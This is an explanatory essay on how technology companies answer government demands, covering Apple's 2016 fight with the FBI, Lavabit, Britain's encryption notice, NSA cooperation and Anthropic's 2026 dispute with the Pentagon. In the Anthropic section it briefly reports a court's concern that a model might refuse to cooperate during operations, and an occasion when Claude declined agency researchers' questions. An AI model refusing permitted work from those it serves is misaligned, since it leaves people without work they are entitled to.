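# When technology companies refuse or quietly help the state, and what it means for AI labs

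## What can a government ask of a technology company, and how can the company answer?

Technology companies hold information and make products that governments want for policing, intelligence and war. A state demand is any request, order or contract condition a government uses to seek a company's help, data or product. Most such demands are routine. According to a Harvard Law Review chapter, *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), Facebook received 32,716 requests for information from US law enforcement in the first half of 2017, covering 52,280 user accounts, and Google received 16,823. Each company produced at least some information for about 80 per cent of the requests it received. The chapter also notes that a company's decision affects both its customers' privacy and whether the police can solve a murder or find a missing child.

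Four American cases show how differently companies can respond to unusual government demands. After 2001, telephone companies secretly helped the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for US intelligence, conduct surveillance without warrants. Apple refused in 2016 to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after its staff protested in 2018. In 2026 Anthropic, the AI laboratory that makes the Claude models, refused contract terms that the Pentagon wanted. The risk each company took by refusing depended first of all on the kind of demand it faced.

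### Legal orders, informal requests and purchase conditions

A legal order binds the company, and help given under one is called compelled assistance. A judge signs a search warrant after finding good reason to expect evidence of a crime. A subpoena, which demands records or testimony, is easier to issue because a prosecutor working with a grand jury can send one without asking a judge first. The company can ask a court to cancel or narrow either. If it loses and still refuses to comply, the judge can find it in contempt and fine it for each day of delay.

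Some legal orders are more secret than others. Apple fought the FBI in open court. In other cases, the judge seals the file or issues a gag order, which bans the company from telling customers, staff or the public that the demand exists. Companies have also challenged gag orders. In October 2017, while a Microsoft lawsuit over them was pending, the US government set strict guidelines on when its prosecutors may use them.

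Demands from intelligence agencies are even more secret. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) set up a secret court to approve surveillance, and section 702 lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant. Congress let section 702 lapse in June 2026, but companies still had to hand over material because the court authorises collection a year at a time and its authorisation outlives the statute, as McDaniel (2026) explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. The current authorisation runs until March 2027, and the public cannot read the court's reasoning for it. In October two Democratic senators accused the Trump administration of illegally withholding the court's opinion, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

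A company can refuse an informal request from an official without breaking any law. If it agrees, that is informal cooperation. *Cooperation or Resistance?* traces such help to patriotism and to companies' wish to stay on good terms with their regulators, which suggests that refusing can have consequences even if none are written down. Agreeing carries a legal risk, because the Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from disclosing the contents of messages without valid legal process.

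Informal requests leave no court record because no judge reviews them, so the arrangements can last for decades. During the Second World War, the telegraph company Western Union gave US intelligence agencies copies of all international cables. This arrangement, Operation Shamrock, continued for another thirty years without any legal basis, until the Senate's Church Committee exposed it in its 1976 report. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Western Union again began helping the government informally.

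A purchase condition is a term that a government department sets when it buys something. It covers what the supplier must deliver and what the government may do with it. A company that rejects the condition usually loses the sale, and the government turns to a substitute supplier, another company able and willing to provide what the first one refused.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. These were its red lines, uses that a company says it will not permit whatever the customer offers. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it bars the supplier's products from defence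 work.

The courts have split over that step. In August 2026 a federal judge blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means, as MeriTalk reported. In September an appeal court upheld a parallel designation under a different statute. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during active operations. Anthropic has asked the full appeal court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The courts have therefore not settled how far the government may lawfully go, beyond declining to buy, when a company refuses a purchase condition.

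Outsiders often learn little about purchase conditions. In *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that filed briefs supporting Anthropic, welcomed the August ruling but objected to a system in which a few people from the military and an AI company set the limits of surveillance in private. Even the supplier normally cannot see how the customer uses a product once it runs on a classified network, a government computer system for secret work.

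A government can also move from one kind of demand to another. It can ask first and get a warrant later. It can also make a purchase mandatory, for instance under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders.

### The possible answers

Companies most often comply openly, obeying the orders they think are valid and publishing counts of them, as Facebook and Google do. A company can also give the government the same help without telling its customers, as Western Union did. Gag orders force some companies to keep quiet, so secrecy alone is poor evidence that a company was eager to help.

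A company can also contest the demand in court. In January 2006 Google refused to obey a Justice Department subpoena for the search queries of millions of users, which the department wanted as evidence to defend an online child-protection law. Google called the request overly broad and said it could expose trade secrets and users' identities. It eventually handed over some of the records. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL had complied with similar subpoenas without objection. Google's motives may have been mixed. Days later it launched a censored search engine in China, and many commentators suspected that it wanted to strengthen its reputation for privacy at home.

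A company's win in court can also be temporary. In 2013, Microsoft refused to give US prosecutors emails it stored in Ireland, and an appeals court eventually sided with the company. In 2018, Congress changed the law so that such orders cover data stored abroad.

In an article whose abstract appeared on the national security law site Lawfare, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes three ways companies resist the government. They litigate, they mobilise legislators and public opinion, and they design products to make surveillance harder. Design takes effect before any demand arrives. If only the customer holds the key to a message, the company can comply fully with a warrant and still hand over nothing readable.

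When a government attaches conditions to a purchase, a company can refuse to sell at all or refuse to sell on those terms, as Anthropic did. It can also withdraw from a contract after starting work, as Google did with Project Maven. If it withdraws late, it cannot take back the work it has delivered, and the government has had time to learn from that work.

The last resort is to shut the service down, and the email company Lavabit is the best-known example.

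### Lavabit, 2013

Ladar Levison owned and ran Lavabit, which had more than 400,000 users and promised them better privacy than its competitors offered. *In re: Under Seal* (2014), the opinion in the case from the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gives the sequence of events.

On 28 June 2013 a magistrate judge authorised the FBI to install a device on Lavabit's system that would record one account's metadata, showing who wrote to whom and when, but not the contents of the emails. Levison told the agents that day that he did not intend to comply, and he ignored their requests to talk for eleven days. On 13 July he offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it when the sixty-day order ended, or periodically as his schedule allowed, with daily updates for another $1,500. The government refused because it needed the data in real time and had no way to check what Levison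 would send.

On 16 July the government obtained a warrant that covered Lavabit's encryption keys. Levison then let the FBI install its device, but without the keys most of what it recorded was unreadable. He had a serious reason to withhold them, because Lavabit used just five pairs of keys for all its customers, so the key that opened the suspect's traffic could open everyone else's. The district judge replied that the government would not collect other users' data, and ordered Levison to hand over the keys by 2 August.

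Levison gave the FBI a largely illegible eleven-page printout of the keys in 4-point type. On 5 August the judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day. Two days later Levison supplied usable keys and then closed the company.

The shutdown did not keep the keys from the FBI. But Levison's resistance deprived investigators of six weeks of data about their target, and closing the service left no new traffic for the keys to decrypt. It remains unclear whether the law entitled the government to the keys. The appeal court upheld the contempt finding in April 2014 but did not decide that question, as *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* notes, because Lavabit had not properly raised it in the lower court. Levison had appeared without a lawyer for part of the case.

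Customers knew almost none of this at the time. In a notice on the website, Levison wrote of refusing to "become complicit in crimes against the American people" but gave no details. In *Give Me Complicity or Give Me Death*, the lawyer Jennifer Granick (2013) could only infer a demand for user data and a gag order. That August, Levison told the news programme Democracy Now! that he could not talk about the choice he had faced. He could not speak more openly until May 2014, after a judge unsealed key parts of the record.

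Few companies could shut down as Lavabit did. In *Lavabit E-Mail Service Shut Down*, Schneier contrasted a business owned by one person with a public corporation that answers to shareholders. Levison, Lavabit's owner, could close it on his own authority, but the managers of a large company would have to explain to investors why they had destroyed it. A firm with several products can instead close just one of them. The security company Silent Circle did this the same week, closing its email service before any government had sent it a demand.

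### Existing data, new tools and sales

People use the word "refusal" for three acts that differ in what the company withholds and in what the government can do next.

When a company refuses to hand over data it already holds, the dispute is over whether the government has a right to see it. The person with the most at stake is usually a customer, who may not know about the dispute. Courts routinely handle such cases, and if the order is valid, the main effect of refusing is delay.

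A demand to build something new requires the company's own engineers to work for the state. The order against Apple told it to disable the features that protected an iPhone from repeated guesses at its passcode, and it also raised the possibility of custom software, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. Apple objected that the code would create a back door to all such devices, which others could exploit. A judge therefore has to consider whether a court can make a company write software and what happens to that software afterwards, as well as whether the FBI may read the phone. Refusal is also more effective in these cases, because the government cannot seize a tool that nobody has made.

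A company is normally free to choose its customers, so it can usually refuse to sell to the government. This differs from defying a court order for evidence or labour. But the refusal binds only that company, and the government can still get what it wanted if a rival sells the same thing.

Real demands do not always fit one of these descriptions. Lavabit's keys already existed, like data, but they would have worked like a new tool because they opened every account. With AI models, selling is harder to separate from building. Steptoe reports that the evidence against Anthropic in the appeal court included an occasion when Claude declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency. A customer who wants a model that never declines is asking the lab to change the model, which is new work even if the request is a condition of purchase.

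The four main cases divide as follows.

| Case | Year | What the government asked for | Kind of demand | Public? | The company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone companies and the NSA | From 2001 | Access to customers' communications without warrants | Informal request | No, until leaks | Complied quietly |
| Apple and the FBI | 2016 | Help, possibly including new software, to get into a locked iPhone | Legal order (All Writs Act of 1789) | Yes | Contested it in court |
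| Google and Project Maven | 2018 | AI to analyse drone footage | Purchase condition | Not at first | Withdrew after staff protests |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | 2026 | Use of Claude for "all lawful uses" | Purchase condition | Yes | Declined the terms, then sued over the designation |

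## How did Apple refuse the FBI in 2016, and did the refusal hold?

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shoot-out with police later that day. The FBI found an iPhone 5c in a car that Farook had used. The phone belonged to his employer, the county public health department, which agreed to a search, and a judge had already issued a warrant. But the FBI could not get past the passcode Farook had set.

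On 16 February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a phone. Apple objected and never wrote the software the FBI wanted. On 28 March the government told the court that the FBI had got the phone's data without Apple's help, and dropped its request, so no court decided whether the order was lawful.

### What Apple had already handed over

Apple had helped a good deal before it refused. According to *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (Decker, Donahue and colleagues, 2016), in which prosecutors asked the court to enforce its order, the FBI had several backups of the phone from iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple could supply them in readable form because it held the keys. The latest was from 19 October, about six weeks before the attack. Phone company records showed that Farook had used the phone to contact Malik as late as November, so the prosecutors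 thought it might hold messages that existed nowhere else, perhaps including some to the colleagues he killed.

Apple's engineers also advised the FBI on other ways to get the phone's data. One was to have the phone make a new iCloud backup, which Apple could have opened. But in the hours after the attack, the county had remotely reset the iCloud password, which made a new automatic backup impossible. The county later said it did this at the FBI's request. Apple and the FBI also considered phone company records and older backups, which held too little, and any computer Farook had paired with the phone, but there was none. Prosecutors wrote that Apple eventually conceded that none of these methods would be enough.

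In earlier cases Apple had gone further and extracted data from locked phones when a court ordered it to. Its published guidelines told police how to word the order. This worked on phones running versions of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, older than iOS 8. Apple changed the design in iOS 8, released in 2014, and told customers that it could no longer bypass their passcodes. Farook's phone ran iOS 9. The prosecutors complained that with this change Apple wanted technology, "rather than the law", to control access to evidence.

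### Why the FBI needed Apple

A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possible values, and a six-digit one has a million. The FBI could not copy the phone's data and run the guesses on a fast computer, because an iPhone combines the passcode with a secret key built into its own chip, so every guess had to run on the phone itself. Apple's security guide put each guess at about 80 milliseconds, so trying every four-digit code would have taken about 13 minutes, and every six-digit code less than a day.

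iOS had features to stop anyone guessing like this. A user could turn on a setting that destroyed essential key material after ten wrong guesses, which would have left the data unreadable for good. The FBI had to assume that Farook's phone had this setting on. iOS also imposed longer and longer waits after repeated wrong guesses, up to an hour by the ninth. And somebody would have had to tap each guess on the screen by hand.

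Judge Sheri Pym's order required Apple to help the FBI bypass the erase setting, send passcode guesses to the phone electronically, and avoid any delay beyond what the hardware needed. The order suggested that Apple write a special version of iOS that would run in the phone's temporary memory and work only on that phone. The FBI would do the guessing, and Apple did not have to find the passcode or break the encryption.

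The FBI might have found other programmers to write such software, although Apple kept the iOS source code private, but getting the phone to run it would have been harder. An iPhone accepts system software only if it carries Apple's digital signature. Apple computes the signature from the software file and a secret number, its signing key, and the phone checks the result with a matching public number. Only the holder of the signing key can produce a valid signature, and changing any part of the file makes the signature invalid. Farook's phone would therefore have rejected software written by anyone else unless Apple had signed it.

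Apple and the prosecutors disagreed about how dangerous the software would be. In a public letter, Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, compared it to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks. The prosecutors replied that Apple could keep the phone and the software on its own premises, let the FBI send passcode guesses remotely, and destroy the software afterwards. Both had a point. A thief who stole a file signed for one phone could not alter it for another without breaking the signature. But once Apple had written the program, it could easily adapt and sign it for another phone. That would have made the next prosecutor's request much easier to make, and the real dispute was over how many such requests would follow.

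### The All Writs Act and the arguments over it

The FBI had a warrant to search the phone, but a warrant does not usually oblige the manufacturer to help. The prosecutors therefore relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other orders. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that courts cannot use the Act where another statute specifically covers the question.

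The leading case was *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). The FBI was investigating an illegal gambling operation and wanted to record the numbers dialled from two telephones. It needed the telephone company to lease it a line for the recording device, and the company refused. The Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the company to help, for three reasons. The gamblers were using the company's lines, so it was not too far removed from the case; the order was not unduly burdensome; and the FBI could not carry out the surveillance without the company. Judges have since applied these reasons as a test of connection, burden and necessity.

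The prosecutors argued that Apple was much closer to the case than a bystander because it had designed and sold the phone and still owned the software that blocked the search, which it only licensed to the user. In its motion of 25 February to cancel the order, Apple argued that it was no more connected to the phone than General Motors is to a company car that a fraudster drives to work.

Before Apple filed its motion to vacate the order, prosecutors had pointed out that it had never called the work difficult. They argued that writing software is no great burden for a company that does it every day, and that Apple could ask to be reimbursed. Apple then estimated that the work would take six to ten staff two to four weeks, which is small for a company of its size. Its stronger argument was that it would have to guard the software or rebuild it for each new order. Manhattan's district attorney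 said his office alone had about 175 locked Apple devices waiting. The prosecutors answered that a court should count only the direct costs of obeying this order, not harm to Apple's reputation or its fears about later cases.

Apple also objected that New York Telephone already used similar recording devices in its own business, whereas Apple would have to create a product it thought dangerous. The prosecutors replied that courts had compelled people to produce new things before. In a 2012 case in Colorado, a judge used the All Writs Act to order a defendant to help produce an unencrypted copy of her computer's contents.

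The prosecutors argued that Apple's help was necessary because technicians from both Apple and the FBI had been unable to identify any other workable method. Apple could not disprove this, but it turned out to be the weakest part of the government's case.

Apple argued that the court should not give the government a power that Congress had chosen not to grant. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone carriers to build networks that police can tap, but Apple said Congress had exempted companies like it. Apple also said the Obama administration had considered asking for a broader law in 2015 and decided against it. The prosecutors replied that the 1994 law covers messages in transit, while Farook's data was stored on a phone, so no statute addressed the question. They added that Congress may fail to act for many reasons, including satisfaction with the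 existing law. Their best example was *New York Telephone*, the 1977 case in which the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a phone company to help install a device that recorded dialled numbers, even though Congress had regulated wiretaps but not yet such devices.

Apple argued that the order violated the First Amendment, which generally stops the government from making people express views they do not hold. Some US courts had already treated computer code as speech, so Apple said that having to write and sign software it considered unsafe would force it to speak against its beliefs. The government replied that the order concerned what the software did, that nobody outside Apple needed to read the code, and that Apple could write it however it liked. An AI lab that the government ordered to retrain a model might make a similar claim, but no court ruled on Apple's, so it offers little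 guidance.

The prosecutors' case was strong on its facts. A judge had found good reason to search the phone, its owner had consented, and its user, Farook, was a dead mass murderer with no remaining claim to privacy. The prosecutors argued that the warrant would be meaningless if a company's design choices could defeat a search in those circumstances. Apple was less concerned with Farook's privacy than with that of its other customers, and with what the government could demand next if this argument succeeded. In his letter, Cook gave the example of an order to build surveillance software that could turn on a phone's microphone.

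### Judge Orenstein's ruling in New York

One judge ruled on the All Writs Act in a different case. In October 2015, prosecutors in Brooklyn asked Magistrate Judge James Orenstein to make Apple open the iPhone of Jun Feng, a methamphetamine dealer. The phone ran iOS 7, so Apple could have opened it without writing new software. By the government's count, Apple had done this at least 70 times before. Orenstein doubted that he had the authority to issue the order and asked for Apple's view before deciding. Apple, which had not contested such orders before, objected.

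On 29 February 2016, while the San Bernardino case was under way, Orenstein refused the government's request. The All Writs Act allows only orders that are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". He did not think this covered an order giving the government a power that Congress had considered and not granted, because prosecutors could then use the courts to get around Congress. He also held that Apple would win on connection, burden and necessity even if the Act did apply. Apple had done nothing to obstruct the search of Feng's phone, and being made to work against its will and business interests was a burden. The government had also made inconsistent statements about what its own investigators could unlock, so he doubted that it needed Apple's help.

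The ruling showed that Apple's arguments could persuade a judge, but Orenstein was a magistrate judge, the most junior kind of federal judge, and his decision did not bind Judge Pym in California. The facts of the two cases also differed. Feng had already pleaded guilty, so the government needed his phone less than it would in a terrorism investigation, but the work it wanted from Apple was also much easier. The Brooklyn prosecutors asked a more senior judge to overturn the ruling, but they withdrew the request in April 2016, before that judge had decided, because someone had given them the passcode.

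### How the FBI got in without Apple

The San Bernardino case ended similarly. Judge Pym was due to hear arguments on 22 March. The day before, the government told her that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way to unlock the phone. Later that year Amy Hess, a senior FBI official who had testified to Congress about the phone, raised concerns about whether the FBI had been able to open it all along. The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) gives the results of the investigation that followed.

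| Date | In court and Congress | Inside the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2015 | | Agents seize the phone |
| 9 February 2016 | FBI director James Comey tells senators that the FBI cannot get into the phone | |
| 11 February | | The chief of the Remote Operations Unit hears at a managers' meeting that colleagues are preparing for court, and starts calling vendors |
| 16 February | Judge Pym orders Apple to help | |
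| 1 March | Comey tells a House committee that the FBI needs Apple | |
| 16 March | | A vendor comes forward with a possible method |
| 20 March | | The vendor demonstrates it to FBI leaders |
| 21 March | The government asks the judge to postpone the next day's hearing | |
| 28 March | The government reports that the FBI has opened the phone | |

Two units in the FBI's technology division had relevant expertise. The Cryptographic and Electronic Analysis Unit, which examined seized devices, mainly for criminal cases, led the work on Farook's phone. The Remote Operations Unit specialised in breaking into computers and networks. Its chief said nobody asked for his help until the meeting on 11 February, ten weeks after the FBI seized the phone. He blamed a long-standing policy that he understood as a "line in the sand" against using national security tools in criminal cases.

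He also knew that one of his regular vendors had been working for many months on a way into that model of phone and was almost 90 per cent finished. He asked the vendor to prioritise the work, and it had a method about five weeks later. So one FBI manager knew that another company was close to a solution when the prosecutors told Judge Pym that only Apple could help.

The investigators found no evidence that anyone had hidden a working method or misled Congress. The FBI could not open the phone when Comey testified, and he and the prosecutors believed what they said, but they relied on a search that had been too narrow. The forensic unit's chief left the search to a senior engineer, who kept no record of whom he had asked. The chief was interested only in tools that partner agencies already had, so the engineer did not ask them to check with vendors. The forensic chief's account conflicted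 with that of the Remote Operations chief. The forensic chief thought the engineer would have consulted Remote Operations, and he described the 11 February meeting as a final "mop-up", but he could not name anyone in that unit whom the engineer had asked.

The forensic unit chief's motive is harder to judge. He admitted that he was frustrated when the vendor's success ended the case against Apple, and that he had asked the colleague who brought in the vendor why he had done so. Hess worried that the chief had wanted a favourable ruling more than a way into the phone. She called the phone the "poster child" for the FBI's wider complaint that encryption was putting evidence out of reach. The Office of the Inspector General said only that the chief may not have been interested in researching every possible solution.

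The FBI disputed part of this account. It said the vendor had developed the method on its own initiative, so the late request had caused no delay. The inspector general thought this did not fit the testimony of the Remote Operations chief, who said the vendor had stopped working on the method until he called. By his account, an earlier call might have opened the phone before the government went to court, while by the FBI's, the method would have arrived in March whatever Apple did. Either way, the FBI could get into the phone through the vendor, so Apple's refusal could not keep it out for long. The *Washington Post* identified the vendor in 2021 as Azimuth Security, an Australian hacking firm.

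Apple's refusal still had an effect. Comey said the vendor's method worked only on a narrow range of older phones. The FBI did not get a signed tool from Apple or a precedent it could use against newer models, and Apple went on selling phones it could not open.

Apple also never had to defy a final order. Judge Pym had invited it to object within five business days if it found the order too burdensome, and it did. Lavabit's owner, by contrast, kept withholding usable keys after the judge had ruled against him. Apple's case ended before that stage, so it is unknown whether Apple would have written the software if it had lost every appeal.

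### Britain, 2025: the same company under a clearer law

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 had already granted the power that Congress had not. It lets the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing and domestic security, give a company a technical capability notice. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that a notice obliges the company to develop and maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives, but does not itself authorise surveillance. That ability can include removing encryption that the company applied. The company can ask for a review, which involves a technical board and a judicial commissioner, and can then go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears cases about surveillance. It needs the Home Secretary's permission to disclose that it has received a notice.

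In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received a notice requiring it to be able to provide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection worldwide. Under this optional iCloud setting, only the customer's own devices hold the keys to backups, photos, notes and most other stored files, so Apple cannot read them.

Apple responded by closing the setting to British customers who had not already turned it on. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* explains that under the ordinary setting, Apple keeps the keys and can answer valid legal requests. iMessage, FaceTime, stored passwords and health data kept their stronger protection. Customers who had already turned the setting on will have to turn it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts. Apple had still not set a deadline for this in November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple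 technical capability notice* (2026) on the community news site anoni.net.

It is hard to say whether Apple refused. It repeated that it had never built a back door and never would, and as far as outsiders know, it hasn't. But Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, judged that Apple appeared to have effectively complied by withdrawing the setting. By giving up the protection in Britain, Apple kept it for customers elsewhere. Police with a warrant can again get the kind of readable backups from new British customers that the FBI got from Farook's account in 2015.

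The US government then pressured Britain on Apple's behalf. President Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China", and Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, ordered a legal review. In July 2025 a British official told the *Financial Times* that the Home Office would basically have to back down, and in August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The judges Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) describe these events and what followed in the tribunal's latest ruling. On 1 October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. Two senior British figures told the newspaper that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it. By most accounts the new order covers only British users. If so, American pressure protected Apple's American users but did little for its British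 ones.

Britain's gag restricted whom Apple could ask for help. Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but not discuss the matter further with Congress. In 2016, by contrast, Cook could publish a letter to every customer on the day of the US court order.

### The fight over secrecy

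Apple first challenged the British demand in early 2025. The Home Secretary wanted to keep even the existence of the claim secret. The tribunal refused, and in April 2025 it revealed that Apple was the claimant and that the case concerned technical capability notices. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals then brought their own claim. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first claim, citing a change of circumstances. Keenan and Basri infer that the Home Office, under American pressure, had withdrawn and reissued the notice or substantially altered it. Apple brought a new claim in July 2026.

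Campaigners made little progress in learning what the notice required. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that the tribunal refused to make the government disclose the terms of any revised notice. In February 2026 the Information Commissioner, who enforces Britain's freedom of information law, held that the Home Office could refuse to say whether it had the information requested (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

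On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice. Keenan and Basri call this the first time a British court has publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. The Home Secretary had argued that confirmation would damage national security, and that ministers and officials had consistently neither confirmed nor denied the notice. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) describes how the judges tested this argument. The government said it had investigated newspaper stories citing Home Office sources and had identified no source, but it gave no details. It also had not assessed whether the disclosures of April 2025 had done any harm. The judges inferred that the government had authorised the briefings.

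The tribunal concluded that adversaries would learn nothing new from confirmation of the UK's encryption order to Apple, because "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). But it accepted that publishing the order's contents would damage national security.

The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. Apple questions whether the Act lets the government regulate the security a company offers its customers, and whether the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Some of it will probably be secret, and perhaps held without Apple. When the tribunal heard the dispute over confirmation, it excluded Apple and the campaigners from one session and had its own lawyer argue in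 their interest.

The government has a serious case. Its spokesperson, whom Martin quotes in full, said that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, a parcel or a car, and that the online world should be no different. According to the spokesperson, the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability that it has used to help the police for years, and the government never has direct access to Apple's systems. The spokesperson added that elected governments and independent judges, rather than company boardrooms, should make decisions about public safety. The public cannot check this description of the notice while it remains secret. Technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, doubted that so much secrecy was useful, writing in 2018 that the details of any such access scheme would probably become public anyway.

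### China, and what the law changed

In mainland China a local company, GCBD, runs iCloud and stores customers' photos, documents and other data inside the country, according to Apple's privacy statement. Apple made this change in February 2018, after a new Chinese cybersecurity law took effect. It told Reuters then that it would also keep the encryption keys to Chinese accounts in China for the first time. Until then the Chinese authorities had needed to go through American courts to get the contents of those accounts, but now they could go through Chinese courts. Apple said that it controlled the keys itself and had built no back door. It does not state on its support pages whether customers of the Chinese service can turn on Advanced Data Protection.

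Apple has also removed apps from its Chinese store when the government required it. In November 2017 it told two US senators that it had so far that year removed 674 apps for getting around China's internet censorship. In April 2024 it removed WhatsApp and Threads after China's internet regulator cited national security. Apple has not publicly challenged any of these demands in a Chinese court.

Critics asked how this fitted with Apple's stand against the FBI. On a call with investors in August 2017, Cook said that American law had supported Apple in the San Bernardino case and that Chinese law was just as clear the other way. If the United States changed its law, he said, Apple would have to obey that too. He overstated how clear American law was, since only a magistrate judge in another case had accepted Apple's argument. But he described Apple's behavior fairly accurately. Apple fought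 hardest where the government's power was doubtful and a judge could hear the dispute in public. In Britain, where the power was explicit, it went to the tribunal but withdrew the feature in the meantime, and in China it obeyed.

Secrecy affected the tactics more than the outcome. Apple could not tell its British customers about the notice, but it also had no way to hide the withdrawal of a security feature from a whole country. Users saw the setting disappear two weeks after the newspaper report and could draw their own conclusions. A gag would be much more effective if a company had agreed to keep the feature and secretly weakened it.

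Market access probably mattered too, though its effect is hard to separate from the law's. Greater China brings in roughly a sixth of Apple's sales, and Chinese factories assemble most of its iPhones, so leaving would be very expensive. Britain is a smaller market, but Apple still dropped one feature there rather than stop selling iCloud. In the United States, Apple never had to choose between obeying and leaving its home market, because the government found another way into the phone first.

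## Why did telephone companies help the NSA without warrants?

The telephone companies that helped the NSA after September 2001 had no order to contest and could not tell their customers what they were doing, whereas Apple could publish the order it was fighting and argue against it in open court. The telephone companies cooperated informally, as the cable companies had in Operation Shamrock. In both periods some company lawyers saw the legal danger, but most of the companies settled for assurances from officials.

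### The cable companies, 1945 to 1975

During World War II, military censors lawfully screened international telegrams. When the war ended, the Army wanted to keep reading foreign governments' messages. According to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, the Army sent two representatives to New York on 18 August 1945 to ask the three companies that carried most international telegrams for access to those messages.

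An official at ITT refused. A vice-president of Western Union agreed to help unless the Attorney General ruled the interception illegal. Army representatives then went back to ITT and suggested to a vice-president that his company would not want to be the only one refusing. ITT's president agreed that same day, at most three days after the company had refused, on the same condition as Western Union. RCA's president was willing to help once he had heard from the Attorney General.

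The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. The Communications Act of 1934 barred anyone who handled an international telegram from revealing its contents. Army and Navy lawyers had given favourable opinions, but the executives doubted that the opinions would protect them in a civil court. They also feared that the communications workers' union, which had often reported minor rule breaches, might expose a major one.

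The executives were ready to ignore their lawyers' advice if the Attorney General, Tom Clark, would protect them. The committee found no proof that Clark promised this in 1945, yet all three companies were taking part by early October. The following March, an Army officer admitted that Western Union and RCA had put themselves in "precarious positions" and noted that only two or three people in each company knew about the arrangement.

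By 1947 the companies wanted assurances from the president as well. That December the defence secretary, James Forrestal, told ITT and RCA that he spoke for President Truman. He promised them no prosecution and, according to the statement that the Church Committee (1975) made public, no exposure while the administration lasted. He warned that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 his office tried to get Congress to legalise the arrangement. A Senate committee approved the change in closed session, but not unanimously, and Forrestal's representative did not want a debate on the Senate floor. Forrestal's successor renewed the assurances in 1949. The Church Committee found no sign that the companies asked again, so they relied on an expired promise for 22 years after Truman left office.

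Meanwhile, the government's use of the telegrams changed. At first its staff sorted paper tapes by hand to pick out the messages of foreign targets. In the 1960s RCA and ITT, which handed over nearly all their international traffic, switched to magnetic tape. The NSA could then search the messages by computer for names on its watch lists, including those of Americans active in the anti-war and civil rights movements. The NSA did not tell the companies about this, and they did not ask. In the program's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

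Western Union supplied less, and at times its own executives did not know about the arrangement. In 1968 a vice-president found an NSA microfilm machine in the transmission room. The courier who collected the film said that he came from the Defense Department and did not know the basis for the arrangement. The copying went on until 1972, when officials found it again and stopped it. At all three companies, the middle managers who ran the arrangement assumed that somebody had settled its legality long before. The companies had decided at the outset to keep no documents, so later managers had no records to check.

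The companies and the NSA both denied exchanging money or favours, and the companies said they had helped out of patriotism. The committee found nothing to contradict them. But the companies had pressed for protection from prosecution three times in four years, so patriotism alone was probably not enough to persuade them.

The defence secretary ended Operation Shamrock in May 1975, as the committee began to ask about it. The committee's findings led Congress to pass FISA, as Democracy Now! recounts. From 1978, a telephone company asked to intercept messages for intelligence purposes needed either a court order or a written certification, from the Attorney General or another official named in the statute, that the law required no order. If it had either, customers could not successfully sue it for helping. The companies therefore had much clearer rules in 2001 than their predecessors had in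 1945.

### What the NSA asked for after September 2001

The fullest account of the later programme is a classified draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), the agency's internal watchdog. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the draft, and it became public in June 2013 (ACLU, *Draft NSA IG Report*, 2013). It identifies the companies only by the letters A to G.

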